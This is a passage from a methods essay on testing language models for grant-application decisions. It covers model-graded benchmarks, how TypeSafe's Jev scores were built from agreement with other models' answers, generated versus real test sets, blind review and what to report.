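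Another model is the cheapest source. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, examined 14,767 papers that introduce or update tests of language models. Language models did some of the scoring in 25.8% of the papers from January to August 2024 and in 40.3% of those from the same months of 2026. About half of the 2026 papers also used test material that a model had written. Wang asks whether such tests provide independent evidence or reproduce the blind spots of the models that helped to make them. (A language model also sorted the papers, and Wang's checks covered whether the papers belonged in the study, not whether the model had classified their scoring correctly.)

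When TypeSafe launched Jev, it published results from four business workflows. Jev scored 67.8%, level with Claude Sonnet 5 and behind OpenAI's Sol (74.1%), at a small fraction of their cost. *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026) reports that these scores measure agreement with the average of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, not correctness. Botmonster Tech also reports that the reference answers were the average of two other models' answers, and adds that TypeSafe says so and acknowledges that its own team wrote the workflows. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree and are probably right.

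Jev agreed with the reference answers in 67.8% of cases, but that doesn't establish how often it was right. If the reference answers were right 90% of the time, Jev could have been right in 58% to 78% of cases and Sol in 64% to 84%, so Jev could be more accurate than Sol. It also isn't clear that the method raised Jev's score relative to the others. Sol and Sonnet come from the same two companies as the reference models and may share some of their mistakes, which would raise Sol's and Sonnet's scores but not Jev's.

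In *Jev*, a post about a later version, TypeSafe AI calls its internal measure of intelligence "likely biased towards our models" and advises developers to trust their own tests first. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida, had claimed at the launch that Jev's probabilities were calibrated, but according to paddo, the company had published no calibration curve to support this. Agreement with other models could not have supported the claim either, because testing calibration requires comparing the probabilities with correct answers.

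A model's answers can still help find cases that a person should look at, but they become risky when nobody checks them. Shah and colleagues prepared a second test, on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, but left it out of their main results because its answer key, made with the help of AI, failed their quality checks. They also cite a clinical benchmark, built with a model's help, in which at least 27% of the reference answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

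### Are generated applications too artificial?

The main objection to this design is that real applications differ greatly from the generated ones. Real applicants contradict themselves, bury figures in tables and describe the same quality in different words. Their strengths also tend to be correlated, whereas the program draws each score independently. A model could do well on the tidy generated sentences and badly on real files. It could also do the reverse if it relies on patterns that only real files contain.

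There is evidence that high scores on standard tests don't guarantee good work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research institute Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for employees. Those tasks aren't decisions about records, so we can't tell much from them about how large the gap between test scores and quality of work would be for a funder.

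Generated tests can also contain cues that their designers overlooked. Shah and colleagues matched their replaced standards with others that a newer document had only updated. After the runs, they found that a replacement usually repeats much of the old document's summary, while an update does not. A model could therefore have distinguished many of the replaced standards from the updated ones by text similarity.

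It is best to pair the generated applications with a private set of real ones. The generated set can show what causes errors, because the program can vary one factor and hold the rest constant. Testing on real applications then gives an estimate of how many errors to expect in practice. Fifty real applications are enough to detect a large gap in accuracy between the two sets. If a model is right on 90% of the generated applications and 70% of the 50 real ones, the standard error of the second figure is about 6.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though a 5-point gap would be too small to distinguish from it.

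The test set has to be private because developers may train later models on anything public. Sending it to a model over the internet is also risky. TypeSafe left closed models out of its comparison because it worried about what their providers might do with its test data. Grant applications contain personal and unpublished information, so the funder needs to settle the terms of use before it starts testing.

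Reviewers should decide each case before they see the model's answer, because knowing the answer may make them more inclined to accept it. In paddo's product-matching test, Jev judged 9,081 pairs of shop listings, and paddo then checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 48. The sample was also small for how the verdicts would be used. All 20 of the checked rejections held up, but if 10% of a model's rejections were wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors about 12% of the time.

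Some checks on real applications need no reference answers. The funder can add the university's history to each application, or reword the prompt, and count how many decisions change. Neither edit affects the right decision, so any changes beyond those that occur when the same request is repeated must be errors in one version or the other. The funder can also replace the scores in real applications with generated ones and have the program calculate the answer. This keeps the untidy language of real files, but someone has to check that the surrounding text doesn't contradict the new scores.

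### What to report

Shah and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and methods of analysis before the main runs, which prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering comparison afterwards. The funder can do the same in a page of notes. Its report should then state:

- the exact version of each model, the date, the reasoning effort and the number of tokens written
- the loads, lengths and margins tested, and the kind and position of the padding
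- the source of the right answers and an estimate of how many are wrong
- the number of applications, wordings and runs, with the full text of every prompt and who wrote it
- accuracy at each combination of load and length, with standard errors that include the variation between wordings
- per-attribute accuracy and joint accuracy alongside the share of correct decisions
- the score with the worst wording as well as the average
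- the number of unreadable replies and how the program scored them
- the results on real applications, separately from those on generated ones
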